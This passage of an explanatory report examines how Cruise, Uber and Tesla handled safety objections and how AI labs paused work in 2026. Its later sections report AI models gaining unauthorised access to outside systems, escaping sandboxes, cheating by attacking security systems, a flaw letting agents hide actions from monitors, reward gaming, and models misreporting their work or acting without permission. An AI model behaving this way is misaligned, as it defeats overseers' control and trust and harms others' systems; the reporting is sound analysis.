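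Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how it had dealt with the authorities. The lawyers interviewed 88 people and reviewed about 205,000 documents, and Cruise published their report in January 2024. They found that more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, knew about the dragging before the company's meetings with officials on 3 October. In several of those meetings, Cruise's staff tried to play a video that showed the dragging, but a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly. The staff had decided to rely on the video, so they didn't describe the dragging in words.

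Cruise did tell officials and the press that another driver had hit the woman first. According to the lawyers, its leaders were fixated on correcting news stories that blamed their car for the crash. Cruise was fair to point out who had started the crash, but it left out the part that most concerned the safety of its system.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the staff had not intended to mislead anyone in the meetings. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. The finding on intent deserves some caution because Cruise paid for the investigation, though the rest of the report is critical of the company. In November 2024 Cruise admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The admission concerned a written report to NHTSA that omitted the dragging, so it doesn't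 directly contradict the finding about the meetings.

The lawyers did not assess whether the driving system was safe, so their report can't show whether Cruise's leaders had responded properly to the warnings about children and holes. It is still good evidence of how those leaders treated regulators after a crash.

Cruise's driverless cars kept running in San Francisco for three weeks after the crash. On 24 October the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, and two days later Cruise paused its driverless service in the rest of the country. Moser blamed the loss of the permits on poor communication, not safety. But the department said it had suspended them both because Cruise had misrepresented safety information and because its cars were not safe for the public. In November Cruise recalled all its cars to update the software (Krisher, 2023, *GM's Cruise self-driving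 unit is recalling all its cars to update software*).

In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay about $2.1 million in penalties for what it had failed to tell the authorities: $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and $500,000 under its agreement with prosecutors. Nobody fined the company for deciding that its cars were safe enough to drive near children, or for keeping them in service after the dragging.

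The suspension hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November 2023. General Motors had made Cruise integral to its plan to sell only electric vehicles by 2035 (Fortune, 2024), and had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The crash surely made that decision easier, but General Motors presented it as a commercial one.

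### How the two companies compare

| | Uber, before Tempe | Cruise, children and holes | Cruise, after the dragging |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was known | Poor supervision, one operator per car, frequent incidents | Weak recognition of children and large holes in some situations | A car had dragged a woman about 20 feet |
| Who knew | Seven executives and lawyers, and many staff | Staff who assessed safety, and whoever approved the precaution | More than 100 employees, including senior leaders |
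| What the company did | Promised a review | Ran fewer cars by day and, it says, made fixes | Kept the cars running for three weeks |
| What forced the halt | Herzberg's death | No separate halt | The state's suspension of its permits |

Before anyone was hurt, Cruise handled warnings better than Uber did. Its staff had a process for finding dangers and wrote down what they found, and somebody chose a precaution, though a weak one. At Uber, a manager had to email his warning to seven people as he was leaving the company. Miller's account suggests that incidents there often weren't reported beyond the people who saw them.

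After the crashes, Uber was the more cautious of the two companies. Its leaders grounded their fleet within a day, before Arizona told them to. Cruise's leaders knew by the next morning that their car had moved off with a person underneath it, but they waited for a regulator to stop them. The fault was in how the car responded after a collision, and every car with the same software had it. A human driver had caused the first impact, and Cruise's leaders may have thought the circumstances too unusual to recur soon.

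Only Uber's crash matched an earlier staff warning. Miller had complained about unsupervised operators, and one of them was watching television when the car hit Herzberg. Cruise's staff had worried about children and holes, but the car injured an adult in a way that none of the reported documents describes, so the dragging doesn't prove those staff right. No collision with a child is publicly known, but the state took the cars off the road before they had driven enough to show whether the worry was justified.

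An outsider could have spotted one of these problems in advance. Anyone in Tempe who looked into a passing Uber test car in early 2018 would have seen one person where there used to be two. They wouldn't have known that supervisors rarely checked on that person, or that a manager had just asked for the second person to be brought back.

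## What did Tesla do with its engineers' objections?

Tesla's engineers often argued with the chief executive, Elon Musk, in person, whereas staff at Uber and Cruise put their warnings in emails and internal assessments. People who worked at Tesla later told reporters why Musk overruled the engineers. Most of the arguments were about two driver-assistance products that the driver has to supervise. Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates on highways, and Full Self-Driving (FSD) also works on city streets.

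The fullest account, which Deccan Herald carried in late 2021, draws on interviews with 19 people who had worked on Autopilot. All of them insisted on anonymity for fear of retaliation, and Musk didn't answer the reporters' questions. Many of the stories have two or three sources each. This is weaker evidence than the email at Uber, though the stories are detailed and name several of the engineers involved.

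### The first years of Autopilot

Musk and other executives chose the name Autopilot in 2014, although some engineers thought it was misleading and preferred names such as "Copilot". Tesla said at the launch that the driver was still responsible. In December 2025 a California judge ruled that the company had marketed Autopilot deceptively, according to a CNBC report cited by Senator Markey's office.

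In late 2014 Tesla began fitting radar to its Model S. Musk disliked how it looked in an open hole at the front of the car and told engineers to cover it with a rubber seal. Some employees warned that the seal could trap snow and ice. Two people who worked on the project said Tesla went ahead without testing the design in winter, and fixed it after customers complained that the radar had stopped working. The stakes were fairly low, but this is the clearest case of Tesla's staff being right, because the failure they predicted happened.

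A more serious dispute followed in mid-2015, when Musk met engineering managers to discuss the second version of Autopilot. One of them, a car industry veteran called Hal Ockerse, wanted to add a computer chip and other hardware that would monitor Autopilot's physical components and provide backup if any of them suddenly failed. Musk refused, arguing that this would slow Tesla's work on a self-driving car. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told reporters that Musk, already angry because Autopilot had malfunctioned on his drive that morning, berated Ockerse for the suggestion. Ockerse soon left the company.

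Ockerse was asking for a safeguard, not reporting a defect. Musk could answer that an attentive driver would take over if a part failed, but that answer wouldn't apply to the driverless car he wanted to build.

Another engineer, Evan Nakano, objected to releasing Autopilot at all. Shortly before the original launch, he wrote that Autopilot's development rested on "reckless decision making that has potentially put customer lives at risk". Tesla released it anyway. The Wall Street Journal obtained documents containing the warning, and Slashdot's *Elon Musk Rolled Out Autopilot Despite Engineers' Safety Concerns, Says Report* relays a summary of its story. The summary doesn't specify which decisions Nakano meant or how Tesla answered him.

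Eric Meadows, an Autopilot engineer, had a similar worry. Police stopped him in mid-2015 while he was testing the system on a Los Angeles highway. They suspected him of drunk driving because the car struggled with sharp turns. He knew he was pushing the system's limits, but he expected customers to do the same. "The last two months I was scared someone was going to die," he told CNNMoney in 2016. Tesla had fired him for performance reasons two months after the incident, so he may have had a grievance. But he was willing to be quoted by name when most of his colleagues weren't.

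### The promise of full autonomy

In October 2016 Musk announced that every new Tesla had the cameras, computing power and other hardware needed for "full self driving". He also said that year that the cars had everything necessary for Level 5, which means driving themselves anywhere and in all conditions. In the Deccan Herald account, two people say that this surprised the engineering team and that some members thought Musk was promising something impossible.

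Sterling Anderson, who led the project, told Tesla's sales and marketing teams not to call the technology "autonomous" or "self-driving" because that would mislead the public. Tesla soon called it "full self driving" anyway and sold a package under that name for up to $10,000. Anderson left two months after the announcement. Slashdot attributes his departure to the marketing, but he went on to start a self-driving company, so he may have had other reasons.

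The published accounts don't record how Musk answered the engineers' doubts about the hardware. He had told Fortune in late 2015 that he thought Tesla had "all the pieces" and only needed to refine them, so he may have believed the promise.

Tesla also made a video to show how autonomous the new system was. Former team members said the car followed a route that software had charted beforehand on a 3D map, which customers' cars didn't have. Three people who worked on the video said the car hit a roadside barrier during filming and needed repairs. The finished video didn't fully show how it was made.

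In fairness to Musk, a car can have all the necessary hardware years before its software is good enough, and Tesla kept telling drivers to supervise. His announcement didn't put driverless cars on the road, but it risked leading people to overestimate the system and stop watching it. Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, has said the language used to describe the cars' capabilities "can be very dangerous".

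Those who doubted the hardware were right. In April 2026 Musk admitted that cars with Hardware 3, a newer onboard computer than the one in the 2016 cars, will never be autonomous (Richman, 2026, *Ex-Tesla Manager Labels Self-Driving Car Tests 'Highly Dangerous' In New Lawsuit*), so the 2016 cars can't be autonomous with their original computer either. Customers are still suing over the marketing, and a *Class Action Complaint* (2026) filed in June accuses Tesla of deceiving buyers for years by presenting driver assistance as autonomous technology.

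### Cameras and radar

Musk wanted Tesla's cars to drive from door to door using only cameras. He told the Autopilot team that people drive with two eyes, so cameras should be enough for a car. Cameras were also cheap and small, and he questioned whether radar was worth the cost and trouble of buying and integrating it.

Many of Tesla's engineers wanted to add other sensors because cameras struggle in heavy rain, snow and bright sunlight. Radar detects objects with radio waves, while lidar, which most of Tesla's rivals used, measures distances with laser pulses. Brad Templeton, who had worked on Google's self-driving project, argued that lidar will always register a truck ahead, even if the software doesn't know what it is. A camera system first has to learn what trucks look like. Better sensors don't always prevent crashes, though. Uber's test car in Tempe detected Elaine Herzberg in good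 time and still hit her.

Some of Tesla's engineers agreed with Musk, arguing that radar was not always accurate and was difficult to reconcile with the camera images. For example, the radar might detect an obstacle on a motorway where the cameras show an empty lane. If the software relies on the radar, the car may brake hard for nothing and risk a collision from behind, but if it relies on the cameras, the radar adds nothing when it might have been most useful. A second sensor helps only if the software can determine which one is right, and engineers could reasonably think their time was better spent improving the cameras.

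Experts disagreed about whether cameras alone were enough. Eight former Autopilot engineers told reporters that the comparison with human eyes was deeply flawed, although some of them said colleagues supported it. Amnon Shashua, chief executive of Mobileye, a former Tesla supplier working on similar technology, thought cameras alone could work eventually but other sensors might be needed in the short term.

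For several years Tesla pursued both approaches. Its cars had radar, and the Autopilot team planned to add more. In October 2016, a few months after a driver died using Autopilot, the company hired a specialist, Duc Vu, to help build its own radar. He left 16 months later after a disagreement with another executive over wiring, and other members of the radar team also left. Tesla then reclassified the work as research.

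In May 2021 Tesla stopped fitting radar to new cars in North America. Musk ordered the change over the objections of senior engineers, who feared it would cause more crashes, according to CarAdvice's *Elon Musk overruled Tesla engineers on removing high-tech radars*, which retells a Washington Post report. Former engineers told the Post anonymously that raindrops or bright sunlight on the cameras could cause basic perception errors. Musk told investors that a vision-only system could be "dramatically safer than the average person". He also said on Twitter that Tesla had tested how removing radar affected safety, but gave no details.

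Tesla left radar out of new cars and also switched it off in cars that customers already owned. If the engineers' fear was justified, switching it off exposed those owners to a risk they hadn't accepted when they bought their cars.

### Tesla's case for going ahead

Musk's main argument was that Autopilot would save lives by reducing human error. A source close to the company told CNNMoney that the Autopilot team's motto was "not to let the perfect be the enemy of the better".

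This argument can be strong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature would prevent ten deaths a month and cause two. Holding it back for six months to remove the fault would avoid 12 deaths but allow 60, so Musk would be right to release it even though an engineer could correctly object that it kills people.

Tesla reasoned this way about its self-parking feature. The sensors might not work properly if a car was parked at the edge of a cliff, but the company weighed that rare danger against the deaths the feature could prevent when drivers back out of their garages. Two sources said that on another occasion, when somebody told Musk the sensors might miss something as small as a cat, he replied that the car moved so slowly it would only endanger "a comatose cat".

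The argument is strongest against an engineer who wants to keep a whole feature off the road. It does little to justify removing radar, because Tesla's cars already had both Autopilot and radar, and drivers could have kept the benefits of both. It applies partly to Ockerse's proposal, since Musk thought the extra hardware would delay the next version. The argument also depends on Tesla's estimate of the lives saved, and researchers have found serious errors in safety statistics the company has published since.

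Tesla's other defence is that engineers could win arguments with Musk. Several employees told CNNMoney that data mattered above all else in those arguments. That rule is fair in many ways, because a junior engineer with good figures can beat a senior one with a hunch. But it favours objections about dangers that have already shown up in the data. Before Tesla released Autopilot to customers, engineers had no figures on how often drivers would take sharp turns with it.

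Musk backed down at least once. He wanted to let videos play on the car's central screen, but a former executive said staff talked him out of it by raising concerns about liability. A Tesla spokesperson said the company dropped the idea because it didn't think it was safe.

### What the video labellers saw

The Reuters investigation of May 2026 includes more recent testimony from nine former data labellers. They had watched footage from customers' cars, marked examples of good and bad driving, and passed problems to engineers. Seven said they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them.

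They described cars hitting dogs, cats and deer, sometimes without braking. One car failed to brake on a freeway off-ramp and hit a concrete wall. Another drove into a construction zone and nearly struck workers. Two of the former employees remembered videos from 2025 in which FSD nearly hit children.

One team in Palo Alto specialised in near misses with pedestrians, and a source said colleagues called it the "trauma team". Its members had special permission to see the footage, which engineers guarded closely, though clips occasionally reached other teams. Two people said they had seen drivers take over at the last second because FSD had failed to recognise pedestrians at a crosswalk.

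The labellers' testimony is good evidence that FSD made these mistakes, though Reuters did not see the videos and Tesla didn't answer its detailed questions. It is not good evidence of how often FSD made them. The labellers' job was to look at problems, so they would have seen frightening clips whether FSD failed once in a thousand miles or once in a million. The nine who spoke to Reuters are also a small share of the hundreds who do this work in Tesla's Utah office, and those willing to talk to a reporter may be the most worried.

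Reuters reports what these employees thought of FSD, but doesn't show that Tesla's leaders or anyone else heard their objections and overruled them. Labellers passed problems on as part of their ordinary work, and engineers may have fixed many of those problems.

Four of the former employees had more direct knowledge of how Tesla prepared for public events. Jacobs reports in *Former Tesla employees say full self-driving is nowhere near as capable* that staff spent weeks collecting video of particular routes and marking lanes, kerbs and traffic signals by hand before a 2024 event at the Warner Bros. studios and before the robotaxi pilot began in Austin in June 2025. cash.ch's *Warum Teslas Mitarbeiter den Robotaxis nicht trauen* adds that Tesla started filming in Austin four months ahead to find the places that were hard for its cars.

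Preparing the routes probably made the Austin cars safer, and Tesla's rivals also map their service areas in detail. But Musk has long said that Tesla's system doesn't need this kind of mapping and will soon work anywhere. The former employees said that Tesla couldn't repeat the effort on a broad scale. A passenger who has a smooth ride along a prepared route therefore learns little about how the same software would drive in an unprepared city.

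The labellers also doubted that FSD was improving steadily. Screens in the Utah office showed how often safety drivers had to intervene, and one former employee told Reuters that the figure went up and down like the stock market. Each update improved some kinds of driving and made others worse.

### A manager's lawsuit over the Houston tests

Javier Medrano, whose lawsuit Campbell reported, managed Tesla's test cars in Houston before the company launched robotaxis there. He filed the suit on 27 July 2026, according to Pulzo's *Escándalo en Tesla* (2026), and claims that Tesla fired him for raising safety concerns.

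Electrek's *Tesla self-driving manager describes scary conditions in robotaxi testing* sets out Medrano's allegations. He became the programme's only operational manager by mid-2024. Tesla then increased his team from 15 cars and operators to 38, working in three shifts around the clock, although its own baseline was one manager for every 15 operators. His duties included checking camera footage, riding along with operators each week and investigating incidents. Operators worked an average of 60 to 80 hours a week.

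The Next Web's *Tesla whistleblower describes dangerous understaffing while testing Full Self-Driving in Houston* reports that some of these operators belonged to Tesla's "Rodeo" team, whose drivers let the cars get into dangerous situations and intervened at the last possible moment to produce training data. If that is accurate, they needed closer supervision than ordinary test drivers.

Medrano says he raised concerns about staffing in February 2025 and received an ultimatum about his performance. In March he asked for time off. At 2:05 a.m. on 30 March, one of the test cars was in a collision, and the operator called him. He says he was so exhausted that he handled the call while asleep, gave unsafe advice and remembered nothing afterwards. A human resources representative allegedly suggested that he set his phone to "Do Not Disturb". Tesla dismissed him on 1 May, days before he was due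 to receive a stock award.

News reports disagree about the collision. Electrek reports that the test car hit a member of the public, but *New Lawsuit From Tesla Manager Calls Self-Driving EVs 'Rolling Hazards'* (Kenney, 2026) reports that another vehicle sideswiped the test car. If Kenney's version is correct, the driving system may not have been at fault.

No court has tested these claims. Medrano is representing himself, wants his job back and now works for a competitor. According to the complaint, Tesla's Autopilot director gave a different explanation, that Medrano had failed to delegate. Tesla didn't respond to Electrek or comment publicly when the suit became news. The court scheduled a pretrial conference for 19 November 2026.

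Medrano says that after firing him, Tesla promoted one of his subordinates and brought in two more team leads from Dallas, which should be easy to check against staffing records. If the fleet stayed at 38 operators, each of the three leads would have had about 13, which is within the baseline. Tesla would then have made the change Medrano had asked for, but only after firing him.

Medrano's complaint, like Robbie Miller's warning at Uber, concerns the people who supervised the tests. Even if Medrano wins, the court won't have found that FSD drives badly.

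### Who could overrule Musk?

Musk lost disputes only when someone persuaded him or customers complained. None of the insider accounts mentions a safety committee that could block a release, or a director who heard an engineer's objection. Such a way to appeal may exist without the former employees knowing about it, but Ockerse apparently had nowhere to take his proposal after Musk rejected it.

Tesla's board can in principle overrule or dismiss its chief executive, but its chair has publicly supported his claims about safety. Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said in July 2025 that FSD was ten times safer than a human driver, and the board's chair, Robyn Denholm, repeated this at the shareholders' meeting that November. She may have believed it after looking carefully at the evidence. But a director who has told shareholders this would find it awkward to suspend the system a few months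 later because engineers consider it dangerous.

At the same meeting, shareholders approved a pay package that could give Musk up to $1 trillion in Tesla stock. Reuters describes self-driving cars at scale as a central promise behind the company's $1.6 trillion market value. A halt that made investors doubt that promise could cost Musk an enormous amount. Those shareholders would lose money too, so they aren't obviously better placed to insist on caution.

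A Texas woman is suing Tesla after her Cybertruck crashed into a concrete barrier on a Houston overpass. She claims, among other things, that the company was negligent in keeping Musk as chief executive, according to Electrek's *Tesla Cybertruck owner sues over FSD crash, alleges ‘negligent’ retention of Musk* (2026). Investors have filed a separate suit accusing Tesla of overstating its progress on self-driving. In April 2026, Tesla asked the court to dismiss the investors' suit, arguing that it had already defeated "nearly identical allegations" in California, according to Law360's *Morand v. Tesla, Inc. et al* (2025).

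Tesla sometimes holds a feature back. Musk told shareholders in November 2025 that the company would look closely at its safety statistics and, within a month or two, let drivers text while using FSD. Six months later, Tesla still hadn't allowed it. The statistics may have been worse than he expected, or lawyers or engineers may have objected, but outsiders can't tell why the feature was delayed.

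### Did overruling the engineers make the cars less safe?

Former employees have told several news organisations, over many years, that Musk overruled his engineers on safety, and they are unlikely to have all invented it. But the evidence on whether his decisions made the cars more dangerous varies from one decision to the next.

Tesla's decision to remove radar has the most evidence. After the removal, US regulators received 107 complaints in three months of phantom braking, when a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, CarAdvice reports. They had received 34 in the previous 22 months, so the rate rose from about 1.5 a month to about 36. Some of the increase could have other causes, because Tesla was selling more cars and changing its software, and owners may complain more once they read that others have had the same problem. Tesla should still explain a rise that large.

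Federal investigators are also examining at least nine incidents, one of them fatal, in which FSD failed in conditions such as fog or sun glare. The engineers had predicted similar failures, but radar might not have prevented the incidents. Joshua Brown's car had radar when he died using Autopilot in May 2016. The camera couldn't distinguish a white truck from the bright sky, and Tesla has never publicly explained why the radar didn't help.

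Tesla may have reconsidered dropping radar. A December 2022 filing with the Federal Communications Commission suggested that the company planned to bring it back the following month. But Jacobs still describes Tesla's driving system as camera-based in 2026.

Less is known about the effects of the earlier disputes. No published account links a crash to a component failure that Ockerse's hardware would have caught. The 2016 promise of full autonomy changed what drivers expected of their cars, but nobody has measured how many paid less attention as a result.

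Tesla could probably answer the question about radar better than anyone else. Because it switched off the radar in cars already on the road, it could compare how often the same cars crashed or braked for no reason before and after the change. Few safety disputes can be tested so directly, though Tesla would have to allow for the effects of other software updates.

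## When have leaders stopped or held back a system?

Musk overruled most of the engineers who argued with him, Uber took its cars off the road only after one killed someone, and Cruise waited for a regulator to act. By contrast, a few leaders have held a system back before it hurt anyone. One of the earliest cases involved the same kind of product as Tesla's Autopilot.

### Google's highway system

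Around 2012, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, was developing driver assistance for highways. Google lent test cars to employees and filmed them. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that people had napped, put on makeup and used their phones while the car drove. Google dropped the product and concentrated on cars that need no supervision.

Google's leaders decided that drivers wouldn't pay attention, and they stopped the project without waiting for a customer to crash. They could have said, as Tesla's leaders did, that the driver is responsible for paying attention. By stopping, they gave up a product they could have sold years before a robotaxi. But Google made its money from advertising and had no car sales to protect, so stopping was easier for it than it would have been for a carmaker. Krafcik's story also reflected well on Waymo,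 which by 2017 was competing with companies that sold driver assistance. Outsiders can't rule out that Google had commercial reasons too.

### Robotaxi recalls and pauses

Robotaxis usually stay in service during a recall. The company improves the software, installs it across the fleet and files a notice with NHTSA. Nearly all recalls are formally voluntary, because the manufacturer files them itself even when the agency is already investigating. The order of events is therefore a better guide than the "voluntary" label to who forced the decision.

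In April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas. Zoox quickly paused its driverless operations, changed the software and recalled 270 vehicles, though it also knew that federal rules required it to report the crash.

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo cars that had driven past stopped school buses. Austin's school district then asked the company to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children. Waymo refused, although a few hours a day in one city is about the least expensive restriction a robotaxi company can make. In December it recalled more than 3,000 cars to fix their software.

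No regulator had ordered Waymo's freeway pause in May 2026, so it is stronger evidence that the company's leaders will stop something themselves, although they ended the pause too soon.

### OpenAI's two pauses

AI laboratories also halted work several times in 2026. In several incidents that year, AI models being tested by companies or independent evaluators gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems.

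OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it when it succeeds at a task. OpenAI also stopped its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each piece of work before letting it resume. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, and the company was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

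The other reason for the pause was a model called Astra. OpenAI had published a threshold for "Critical" cybersecurity ability. A model meets it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. When early tests suggested that Astra might meet the threshold, OpenAI slowed the model's development and release. A White House official said the company had told the administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

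OpenAI later confirmed that Astra met the threshold. It still released the model in September because it judged its new safeguards sufficient, but at first it limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra never tried. The results are encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the test and decided what result was good enough.

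OpenAI has not said how much the pause cost, only that the new security work involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored.

The monitoring comes with a rule about when to stop. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as the engineer with the near-miss recordings would want. However, the rule applies only to alerts from software, so an engineer worried about something the software hasn't flagged still has to persuade someone to pause.

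In September, soon after the new system began, a research model got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*.

During this second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, and used them to reach the live internet. Without the pause, these faults would have remained while training continued. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after it had stopped (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes its statement).

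Outsiders have had some access to these safeguards. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in 2026. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

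### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra bears most directly on whether leaders will listen to their own staff. The company had planned to release the model, a successor to Astra, in October 2026. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, and that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar".

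Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that could be unsafe. These faults came partly from an improvement, because OpenAI had made the model less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. Jain described the problem as finding the right line between staying within scope and avoiding laziness.

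GPT-6.1 had caused no reported harm, and OpenAI was holding its annual developer conference the next day. The company had launched new models at earlier conferences, so it gave up something of value because of a test result. It is still unclear how much resistance the researchers met. Mint attributes the decision only to "the company", and executives may have agreed with the researchers from the start. Jain's account also contains no test scores, so outsiders can't judge how far the model fell short.

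The halt lasted less than two months. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it described as its most capable model for complex professional work, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's accompanying safety document in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The document reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model does what people intend. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and better at evading some monitoring.

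Leaving out obstacles resembles the dishonesty that Jain gave as a reason for shelving GPT-6.1. The fault may be much milder in the new model, or OpenAI may have decided to accept it. Scores for both models on the same test would show which.

### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks after its models were involved in incidents. It also stopped letting outside organisations test the cybersecurity skills of its unreleased models, and resumed the tests after agreeing safer practices with those organisations. Most of the training had resumed by 31 August, when Anthropic disclosed the pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some high-risk training tasks were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring.

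Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that, according to Anthropic, its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic's own pause was probably under way by then, or had only just ended, but outsiders would have struggled to guess this from what the company was saying.

Anthropic also described two halts from earlier in the year, before the incidents became public. In February it noticed that a model in training was gaming its rewards. When the company tried to reward honesty, for instance, the model piled on disclaimers. Anthropic threw away three days of training, went back to a version from before the model learned to game the rewards, and changed the tasks.

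By spring the company was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to the tasks for about a month while staff rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks as faulty and reinstated them only after repairs. Around the same time, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features.

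The researchers had good reason to worry about faulty tasks. Anthropic later trained a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other systems. None of the company's public models did this to the same degree. Anthropic ran the experiment on its own model, but the result is evidence against its training methods as well as for its precautions.

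The company also admitted that its automated monitors had flagged certain tasks as faulty, but human reviewers had dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

Meta also delayed a model called Muse in 2026. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited safety and security concerns, but he has given outsiders little information to check that explanation.

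| Halt | Who raised the doubt | Who decided | Had harm occurred? | Cost | Can outsiders confirm the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google drops highway driver assistance | Google's own user tests | The project's leaders | None reported | A product it could have sold early | No, only Waymo's later account |
| Zoox pauses its robotaxis, 2025 | Nobody named; a crash prompted it | Zoox | A collision | Some lost service | Largely, from the crash and recall |
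| Waymo's school bus recall, 2025 | NHTSA and a school district | Waymo, during NHTSA's inquiry | Cars had passed stopped buses | A software update | Yes |
| Waymo pauses freeway rides, May 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | A car had driven onto a flooded road | Freeway service | Partly |
| OpenAI's August pause | Nobody named; an incident and internal tests prompted it | OpenAI, no person named | Yes, to another company's systems | Two weeks of some training, longer for the largest run | The incident, but not the reasoning |
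| OpenAI delays Astra | Internal tests | OpenAI, no person named | None reported from Astra | A later release | Partly, because the threshold is public |
| OpenAI's September pause | Automated monitors | OpenAI, no person named | Unauthorised internet access | 11 days of training | Partly |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers | OpenAI, no person named | None reported | A planned release | No, only OpenAI's account |
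| Anthropic's rollback and freeze, February and April 2026 | Staff and monitoring tools | Anthropic, no person named | None reported | Three days of training and a month without changes | No, only Anthropic's account |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training | Nobody named; incidents prompted it | Anthropic, no person named | Yes, unauthorised access to real systems | Several weeks of some training | The incidents, but not the reasoning |
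| Meta delays Muse | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | A later release | No, only Zuckerberg's statement |

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic was not obliged to make its summer pause. It had promised to stop training powerful models if their abilities outgrew its ability to control them, but in February 2026 it removed that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages its models' risks.

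Anthropic's reason was that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Axios quotes part of this reasoning. Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if its rivals didn't make similar ones.

Critics answer that the promise mattered only if it held under competition, because a company with no rivals loses little by pausing. They can also point out that Anthropic replaced the promise with a published list of safety goals and a report on risks every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic acknowledges missing the goals would "reflect poorly" on it but calls them "no hard commitments".

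Which side is right depends on the danger. If the worry is that somebody will eventually build an uncontrollable AI system, a pause by one company may only change who builds it. But if a company's own model might break into other people's computers next week, pausing that model prevents the break-in whatever rivals do. Robotaxis are like the second case, because a Waymo car in the depot can't hit anyone and keeping it there doesn't make Zoox's cars more dangerous. A robotaxi company therefore can't use Anthropic's argument to excuse ignoring a defect, and an AI laboratory can use it only for the first kind of danger.

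OpenAI still has its own commitment to "respond appropriately", which may include slowing or stopping, if it finds that going ahead would pose an unacceptable safety risk. The company cites the August pause as an example. But it decides both what is unacceptable and what is appropriate, so a researcher who disagrees with its leaders can't easily accuse them of breaking the promise.

### When employees object together

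In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with directors, regulators and an independent body, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. They did not ask any company to stop a particular system.

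In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees signed another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which called for more coordination over the speed of AI development. Their employers were much more welcoming this time. Axios reports that the leading AI companies jointly signed it. Anthropic said that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed, and that it wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for pacing as soon as possible.

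Leaders can support a letter like this more easily than an objection to their own next release. The signers want a rule that would slow competitors too, and leaders don't have to stop anything until the rule exists. Axios noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases and pausing some work, "but neither is stopping". Still, the signatures may help an individual engineer, because a manager can't as easily treat her as the only person worried after a thousand colleagues have signed a letter raising the same general concern.

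### What the halts have in common

Most of these halts were short or narrow. Only Google gave up a product for good. OpenAI stopped for days or weeks, Anthropic kept much of its training going, and the robotaxi companies soon put their cars back on the road. These were sensible responses to faults that engineers could repair, but they are weaker evidence of what leaders would do if a repair took two years or if nobody knew how to fix the fault.

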